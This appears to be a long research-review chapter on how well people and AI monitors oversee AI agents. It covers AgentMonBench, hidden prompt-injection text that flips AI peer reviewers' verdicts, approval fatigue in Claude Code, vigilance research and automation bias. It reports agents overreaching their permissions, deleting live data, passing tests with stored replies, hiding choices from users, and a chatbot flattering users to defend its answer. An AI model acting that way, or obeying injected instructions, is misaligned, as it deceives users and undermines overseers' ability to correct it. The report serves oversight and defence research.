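Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether AI monitors can bring such choices to the user's attention. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

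- **SpecGAP** gives the monitor a program and a task description from which the researchers have removed several requirements. The monitor has to find the important behaviour that the description no longer specifies.
- **SilentSwap** contains programs in which the researchers changed five behaviours so that they contradict the description but still pass the existing tests. One change might replace a scoring rule that requires exact matches with one that accepts similar answers.
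- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the choice that the user should have been asked about.

When eight models worked from the original material, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of FeedbackTrace sessions, and their scores for explaining the changes in SilentSwap ranged from 0.125 to 0.690 out of 1. For three of the models, the average share of FeedbackTrace sessions with correct evidence fell from 66.7% in the shortest third of sessions to 42.2% in the longest third.

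Sun and colleagues also propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a way to organise the evidence. It groups the record of an agent's session into activities, each linking a user's demand to the agent's actions and response. Every item keeps a link to its place in the original record. Using the graph raised the share of FeedbackTrace sessions with correct evidence for all eight models, from an average of 50.5% to 56.4%. In the longest third of sessions, the gain was about 11 percentage points for the three models examined. Even so, the best models found correct evidence in only 61% of sessions.

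The researchers then added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a connection test had passed using only a stored reply, so nobody knew whether the live connection worked. In another, data reserved for validation had leaked into training and produced an apparent improvement. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review tools, and in none without them.

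These demonstrations are promising, but the benchmark measures AI monitors rather than people, so it doesn't show whether a user would understand the warning or act on it. FeedbackTrace also covers only choices that users eventually objected to, and choices that nobody noticed may be harder to find.

### Four remedies and their limits

When a file arrives, software can draw each page as an image, read the words from the image, and compare them with the text extracted from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text may be hidden. Wang and colleagues recommend this comparison, along with isolating suspicious metadata and external resources. The comparison would probably have exposed the Taylor & Francis prompt, but only if the journal had checked the revised manuscript as well as the first submission.

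Comparing displayed text with extracted text won't flag Gal's reworded abstracts, because the two are the same. It can also miss manipulation through figures, which has changed AI reviewers' scores in experiments. Some differences will be harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so a person has to check what the software flags.

The pipeline should also treat incoming content as material to assess rather than instructions to follow. Telling the model this in its prompt is the simplest method, but it is unreliable. Tomazini and colleagues repeated their experiment with a request to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, and 76.8% of the verdicts still changed. DeepSeek-V3 recognised the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but changed its verdict in 99.4%.

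The warning worked better against dishonest authors than that overall figure suggests. The models had initially accepted most manuscripts, so most of the hidden instructions asked for rejection, which no author wants. In 77 cases, the instruction asked a model to accept a manuscript it had initially rejected. The verdict changed in 58 of these (75%) without the warning and in 31 (40%) with it. Wang and colleagues add that a prompt designed to detect hidden instructions becomes less effective when the attacker can adapt to it.

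A stronger approach is to limit what the system can do, whatever the model has read. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a vendor's note can mislead the agent, but it can't change the user's restriction or the record of what the agent did. The software can also block an action without asking anyone. With two small open models, this cut the number of malicious runs in which the agent took unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. But treating a document as data doesn't correct false contents, such as an inflated repair bill.

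The reviewer should see the source beside the model's summary, so that they can check what the summary claims and what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which adding code, logs and execution records to research papers raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%. But reading the source takes up some of the time that the summary saved. An ordinary view of the source also won't show hidden text unless the screen highlights what the earlier comparison found.

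The source may be false too. In the court case *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated transcripts appeared under the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. According to Hopkins in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, the opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. They discovered the forgery by using evidence from outside the document, which a source panel alone doesn't provide.

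The last remedy is to tie each approval to the exact version the reviewer approved. Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in risk and investigations, describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version without them, but the uncorrected draft reached the court.

Software can prevent this by taking a digital fingerprint of the file when the reviewer approves it, as with signed X-rays, and checking it against the file about to go out. For an agent's action, the fingerprint should cover the tool, the recipient, any sum of money and the contents of any attachment. If anything has changed, the approval no longer counts and the reviewer has to look again.

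A fingerprint can detect changes made after approval, but it can't correct a bad approval. If the user approves report.csv without knowing about the raw invoice rows, the system will still send that file. A fingerprint also misses changes to anything it doesn't cover. For example, if the approved recipient is a mailing list, somebody could add a member between the approval and the sending.

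## What happens to attention after many approvals?

Tying an approval to an exact file or command helps only if the person who gave it was paying attention. Someone working with a coding agent may answer dozens or even hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how many people notice when one of those prompts asks them to approve something dangerous.

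### One dangerous command in each session

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic wanted most users to switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this automated check with human approval.

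A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

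Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including nearly all of those the testers refused, and its catch rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5%, which looks like fatigue, accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had been as alert as those early in a session, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved. Most testers approved even early in a session, perhaps because they had already learned to click through prompts in other work, or didn't expect anything in a paid exercise to be dangerous.

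Some of the decline may have a cause other than fatigue. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the dangerous prompt late may have included more of them. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show that prompt, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then.

The post also gives no false alarm rate for the testers. As a rough comparison, real Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused ordinary commands at the same rate, they were four to five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, but after 50 prompts the danger made little difference to their answer.

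### Would people be more careful with their own projects?

The testers had little to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in an environment built for a study. A developer who could wipe out a week of their own work might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and a developer on a familiar project may have already clicked through thousands of prompts. It's hard to say whether 13.6% is too low or too high for ordinary work.

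The testers' background also matters, because someone who doesn't write software could read every word of a command and still not realise what it would delete. Anthropic describes the testers as professional testers in the text of its post but as developers in the caption of its chart.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which makes the test more realistic because a second one would have been less of a surprise. But with one answer per person, we can't tell whether a few testers would catch most threats or nearly everyone would catch one occasionally. The difference matters to employers who can choose their reviewers.

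Anthropic published these results to justify removing the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works poorly. It still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if people pay more attention when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment didn't test.

Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

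The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the main conclusion. He wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make them safe. But he pointed out that the automated check would still let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

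### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported 93%. The two figures may cover different users and different kinds of prompt, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean people became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Most refusals probably happen because the reviewer wants the agent to do the job another way, not because the command is dangerous.

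Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they aren't careless about everything the agent shows them. A plan is written for a person to read, it comes up much less often than a command, and the user probably has an opinion about it. Rejecting a bad plan can also save hours of work, while reading one more routine command usually gains the user nothing.

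This suggests that people would review a few meaningful decisions more carefully than a long series of technical ones, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan. Users have many more reasons to reject a plan than a single command. For example, the plan may be too complicated, or they may have changed their mind. Nobody has repeated Anthropic's experiment with a harmful step slipped into a plan. If the agent reads a planted instruction halfway through the work, that instruction won't appear in the plan the user already approved.

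### Prompts that never appear

Many people avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that control the computer). As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some of these commands in advance. Such a rule can be narrow, but 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed programs that can run any code they are given, which is nearly as permissive.

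If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and people caught 13.6% of them in sessions with prompts on, skipping prompts in a quarter of sessions would lower the overall catch rate to about 10%.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt had appeared but was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Because every report involves damage, we can't use them to estimate how often switching off prompts leads to damage. But they do show how bad prompts lead users to switch prompts off, since a user who can't learn anything from a prompt has little reason to keep it.

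### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People do much better when they expect threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. More than 40,000 runs produced 409,000 decisions, about ten per run. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed about one threat in three.

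Players missed 11.7% of the blatantly destructive commands, which are probably the closest match to Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" ones. They missed 35.0% of commands that went beyond what the agent needed, such as opening a file of passwords. The threat they missed most often, at 64.7%, was a command to run a script with a harmless-sounding name. The log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server, but many players apparently didn't read it.

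Players also blocked a lot of legitimate work. They stopped one harmless settings change 59% of the time and a routine command that clears out old files 45% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent of players approved everything.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar catch rate in a calmer setting. The participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and about 6% of the actions the task required.

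| Source | Share of bad items | Prompts per session | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Varied, more than 50 for some | 13.6% |
| Yan | 39% | 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 10 | About 66% |

The low base rate of bad items may well have hurt Anthropic's testers, but too much else differed for the table to prove that people catch more when bad items are common. Unlike the testers, Wauters' players had come to look for threats. The game also froze for a few seconds after a mistake, which taught players what to avoid. Many of them had found the game through Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and the dangerous commands were different. Players also had less time to tire, although they did miss more towards the end of a run, perhaps because time was running out.

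Yan's other groups suggest that showing fewer prompts is not enough. For one group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left participants to review the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Overreach made up 70% of these prompts, yet people blocked 53.9% of it, no more than those who saw all 18 actions. They may not have noticed in two minutes that the prompts had become more worrying on average. Disagreement about what counts as overreach also limits the catch rate here. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport, though nobody had asked it to.

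A third group could set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked them about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. Still, people who say they want to decide each case don't necessarily examine it.

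### People miss what they rarely see

Psychologists have isolated the effect of the base rate in visual search by giving people the same task and changing only how often a target appears. In one experiment (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched images somewhat like those at airport baggage control. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

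Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern when people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Ten participants missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when 2% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%.

Another ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, and rarity had no statistically significant effect. They had often seen the tool but pressed the usual "nothing there" key too quickly.

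An approval prompt could offer the same chance by delaying an email or a deletion for a few seconds after the user approves it. This would help someone who notices the mistake just after clicking, but not someone who never understood the command.

Speed probably matters too. Participants in the laboratory task took less than three seconds per picture on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each approval, which is closer to the laboratory pace than to the radiologists'.

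A type of threat can also be rare even if threats as a whole are not. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches from a game about finding illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A claims handler who regularly sees exaggerated repair bills may therefore still often miss a kind of forgery that turns up once a year.

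Some of this leniency is rational. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should refuse an item when

L > ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

Here L is how many times more likely the evidence is if the item is bad than if it is good. The base rate of bad items is b, F is the harm from stopping a good item, and M is the harm from letting a bad one through. If both mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is about 1.9 when 34% of items are bad, as in Wauters' game. It is 999 when one item in 1,000 is bad, so the reviewer should let almost everything pass.

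If letting a bad item through does 1,000 times as much harm as stopping a good one, the threshold falls to about 1, and even slight suspicion justifies a refusal. High stakes can make up for a low base rate, as long as the reviewer feels them. Anthropic's testers had no files at risk, and every refusal interrupted their task.

### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched their screens, even though they were trained and had good reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter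 of *Workload Transition*.

Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments found that the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. It also tends to be worse when harmless events come faster, even if the share of events that matter stays the same. Doubling the number of items a reviewer sees per hour may therefore lower the catch rate.

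The observers can often still tell a signal from a non-signal as well as before. But they become less willing to report one, possibly because they have learned how rare signals are, so their catches and false alarms both decline. This ability seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a heavy load on memory. If a reviewer of routine claims raises fewer false alarms over time, that could therefore mean better judgement or just a greater readiness to approve.

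Mackworth's task is much closer to watching an agent's log than to answering approval prompts. A person who watches the log scroll past, ready to press stop, has to notice a problem without being prompted, as the radar observer does. An approval prompt waits for an answer, and the user does other things between prompts.

### The same warning, again and again

Repetition itself makes people respond less and less to what they see, an effect called habituation that can begin almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to fall after that.

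Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer, using brain scans, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment on permission warnings. People heeded the warnings much less by the end, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a statement from the researchers' university, such changes led people to notice and follow warnings 20% more of the time.

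In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the dangerous prompt differed from the others only in its text. Varying the design might have made more testers read it. But people can't tell from a new colour what a command does, and they may learn to ignore colour changes if every harmless prompt changes colour too.

Something similar may happen over months to people who review code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their experience and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

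The rise from 27.9% to 42.4% may partly reflect a changing mix of people, since those who review the most can count for more in the later tenths. Comparing the early and late reviews of the same 400 people is safer, and shows a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of them became more likely to approve, while 28% became less likely.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. The changes didn't get shorter, and reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But the agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after submission instead of 3.9, but a change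 can sit in a queue for most of that time, so the delay is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

### What developers notice about their own attention

Some developers notice that they have become less careful about reviewing agents' requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. When asked about changes over time, 33.6% said they had become less careful.

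One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would skip reading and only test whether the result ran.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention, but it depends on recognising which requests need a closer look. The players who approved a script with a familiar name probably thought the request was routine, and an attacker would want a harmful action to look routine.

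These are self-reports from volunteers whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. People may not notice how little they read, so Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Nobody has yet tested the same developers with a dangerous prompt to see whether those who say they read carefully catch it more often.

Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have wanted each action, or may have been tired or short of time. The researchers conclude that if a permission system learns from past decisions and records every click as a preference, it could turn a user's lapse of attention into a standing permission. The next dangerous command would then produce no prompt.

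## Does seeing the AI's answer make reviewers miss its errors?

Even attentive reviewers can go wrong, because the AI's answer is often the first thing they see. Automation bias leads people to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when the contrary information is correct. The idea comes from social psychology research, which found that people rate decisions by other people more favourably than neutral objects, and later that they show similar favour to decisions by machines. Automation bias became a practical concern as aircraft cockpits, intensive care units and nuclear power plants gained more computerised aids and their operators' work increasingly became monitoring.

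Manipulated inputs make the problem worse because, when the manipulation works, the reviewer sees a wrong answer. A claims handler who opens an inflated repair bill may read "covered, not suspicious, £1,900" before reading the bill. If that verdict makes them look less closely, the manipulation has weakened the human check as well as the model's.

To find out whether seeing the AI's answer makes reviewers miss errors, researchers have to compare people who see a wrong answer from the AI with people who judge the same item on their own. Two large recent experiments made a different comparison, so they show how people respond to a wrong answer but not how many misses it caused.

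### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one grade each. Every teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise, a checklist that marked each of the five parts as right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

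The suggested grade was always a 5, which was three points off. About half the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct part, which deserved a 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the suggestion was labeled as coming from a colleague or an AI. They measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points.

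| Fair grade | Suggested grade | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 (too harsh) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5 (too lenient) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

For harsh grades, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, the study's headline figure of 22%, after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%.

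Either way, the effect is small compared with the errors that teachers left in place under both labels. The checklist made the right grade almost obvious, yet teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh grade still missed the right one by 1.4 points on average. The suggested 5 may have pulled their grades towards it. But every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate its influence from ordinary differences in how teachers grade.

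Someone who manipulates an input usually wants a lenient error, such as a paid claim or an accepted paper. When grades were lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes this to people reading strictness as competence and not giving a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

Lenient errors are still risky. Teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the suggestion was too lenient than when it was too harsh, regardless of who had supposedly made it. They may have wanted to give a weak student some credit for effort, but a claims handler may be just as reluctant to disappoint a customer. The estimate of the AI label's effect on lenient grades is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ranges from the label reducing the gap from the fair grade by 0.63 points to increasing it by 0.41. However,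 an analysis of all the teachers together did find that the label mattered more for harsh grades.

The teachers' ratings only partly support the competence explanation. They rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both scenarios, though the difference was smaller for harsh grades. But a statistical analysis in the same paper attributes 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades to higher perceived ability, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

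### Checking figures against the table they came from

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to office work. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors of the kinds that language models make. Each screen showed a table from a report, the suggested figure for one year and one category of emissions, and the rules for which figures count. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

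Participants caught 82% of the figures with a misread digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, such as one in the right category but for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

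Participants missed nearly one in five misread digits, even though they only had to compare two numbers on the same screen to catch them. Someone planting a false figure would be more likely to succeed with an error that breaks a rule, because the number itself matches the document. However, no group did the task without the AI's suggestions. Many participants may have missed the rule-breaking errors because they didn't understand the rules, and would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

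The researchers randomly varied three features of the task, including the accuracy of the first three suggestions, which were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no clear difference to how people judged the remaining seven, so the early suggestions apparently didn't change how suspicious they were. Ten tables may be too few to show what happens over months of working with a system that is nearly always right.

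Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of the basic £1.95, made no clear difference either. People may have thought they had little chance of winning it, or they may already have been trying their best.

The third change required people to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those who had to do this marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) have since published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* under the same title. The abstract again reports fewer corrections and more missed errors, and doesn't mention an effect on accuracy.

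Unchanged accuracy offers little reassurance to an organisation worried about fraud, because accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, while paying a forged claim usually costs more than checking an honest one twice. Many real review screens also make refusing harder than accepting, since the reviewer has to give a reason or contact the customer. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging takes no more effort than accepting, but they didn't test this.

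A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. Those with less favourable views of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these participants may explain the difference.

The grading study seems consistent with this result. Within it, teachers who thought more highly of the grader's ability tended to leave more of its error in place. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that teachers' distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". But she was describing teachers as a group, whereas Beck and colleagues compared individuals, so both findings can be true.

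### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' judgements with and without an AI's answer, and its main finding seems to be the opposite of automation bias. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI, CheXpert, gave the probability that each of several conditions was present. The researchers scored the radiologists' answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

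The AI agreed with those specialists more closely than 78% of the participants did. Even so, seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's.

The average combines gains and losses. The radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the prediction also hurt the performance of radiologists who, on their own, would have been confident that the patient didn't have the condition. This is direct evidence that seeing an AI's answer can make experts get a case wrong when they would otherwise get it right. However, the evidence comes from unmanipulated X-rays and mostly uncertain predictions, and a model that has accepted a forgery may be very confident.

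To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine two pieces of evidence:

ln(O₂) = b × ln(L) + d × ln(O₁)

O₁ is the radiologist's odds that the condition is present before seeing the AI's prediction, and O₂ is the odds afterwards. L is how many times more likely the prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. The weight b shows how much the radiologist relies on the AI, and d shows how much they rely on their own reading. A radiologist who combines the evidence perfectly has b = d = 1.

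In this model, automation bias means that b is larger than d. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. The researchers call this automation neglect.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. The prediction and the reading were based on the same X-ray, so the prediction often repeated information the radiologist had already used. A perfect reasoner would calculate L using only the new information in the prediction.

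An invented example shows how the two mistakes combine. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI bases its prediction only on the same shadow. Taken alone, such a prediction is four times as likely for a patient with the disease as for one without it.

- If the radiologist treats the prediction as new evidence and gives it full weight, the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%.
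- With the estimated weights, ln(O₂) = 0.26 × ln(4) + 0.88 × ln(1/4) ≈ −0.86, which is a chance of about 30%.
- The correct answer is still 20%, because the prediction adds nothing.

The radiologist's estimate has moved much less than it would have if they had given the AI full weight, but it has still moved too far. In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the prediction as independent evidence also pushed the estimate in the wrong direction, given the information the prediction added. In those cases, the radiologists did worse with the AI than without it.

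The same mistake matters a great deal for forged documents. If the model and the reviewer both accept a forged repair bill as genuine, the same detail may well have caused both errors. The reviewer may still feel that two separate checks have confirmed the bill.

### Too little trust on average, too much when it counts

A reviewer who gives the AI's answer the same weight on every item can rely on it too little when inputs are genuine and too much when they have been manipulated. A weight of 0.26 is too low across all the X-rays because the AI is usually right. But when a manipulated input has made the AI answer wrongly, the right weight is zero, and any reliance on its answer moves the reviewer toward the error.

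Training reviewers to rely more on an accurate model should improve their results on ordinary work but also make them more likely to miss a manipulation. An organisation that measures only accuracy on ordinary work would see the improvement but not the added risk.

Differences between the reviewers also matter. The radiologists had years of practice and formed their own opinion of each image. Many of the people checking emissions figures had probably never seen such a table before, so they had less basis for judging the AI's suggestion. Results also varied among the radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI.

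### When the reviewer argues with the chatbot

A reviewer who doubts an AI's answer may ask it to explain or reconsider. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from MIT's business school, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this. They were using OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

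The chatbot kept to its original conclusion throughout the consultants' questioning. When they first questioned a recommendation, its replies added statistics and other information to support it. After more questions, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency. If the consultants persisted, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One reply apologised for the confusion and pointed out that the user hadn't supplied any financial data.

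*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be those who challenged the chatbot. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. His second objection is more serious, because a chatbot that defends a reasonable recommendation is doing what the user needs. Walsh also doesn't report how often the consultants gave in and accepted something false, so the study shows what persuasion they faced but not how much damage it did.

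Even a chatbot that readily revises its answers would be a poor way to check for manipulation. Its second answer is based on the same forged invoice as the first, and any hidden instruction in the file may affect the second answer too. Walsh recommends that employees check facts outside the chat, which avoids both problems.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

In the radiology experiment, having reviewers judge each case before they saw the AI's answer doesn't seem to have been enough to make the AI helpful on average. In one part of the experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then read the same cases again with its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues report that their main results hold across all parts of the experiment, including this one.

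This isn't a proper test of the remedy. The researchers used this order to rule out the possibility that radiologists remembered earlier predictions, not to compare it with showing the AI's answer first. The second reading also gave the radiologists another look at the X-ray, which could have helped or hurt regardless of the AI. And they were free to change their answers, so the prediction could still mislead them.

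If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, the organisation can measure how often they drop a correct suspicion after seeing it, even if judging first doesn't improve the final answer. But judging first requires a full reading of every item. It also can't help a reviewer who wouldn't have spotted the forgery alone, and many people in the image experiments missed the forgeries.

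Agarwal and colleagues favour a different arrangement, in which either the AI or a radiologist decides each case, and rarely both together. They calculated from their data that if missing a disease is harmful enough, radiologists should handle about half the cases for one common finding, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. For unmanipulated X-rays, this could improve decisions and save time. But the AI's prediction determines who gets the case, so a manipulated scan that makes the model confident would probably never reach a radiologist.

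Another popular remedy is to show reviewers an explanation of the AI's answer, in the hope that they will spot bad reasoning. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* is a consultancy's account of research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington that tested explanations. People evaluating proposals agreed more often with a panel of four experts when they saw a plain recommendation to pass or reject, but adding an explanation written by a language model removed that improvement. The effect was strongest for recommendations to reject, which people became more willing to follow.

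Reviewers may miss an AI's errors even when they see how their decisions turn out. DHInsights reports two experiments in which doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The doctors saw whether each patient recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels were meaningless. But they judged the medicine according to the labels, even in the second experiment, where patients recovered just as often without it. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study. Claims handlers usually get much less feedback, since nobody tells them which of the bills they approved were forged.

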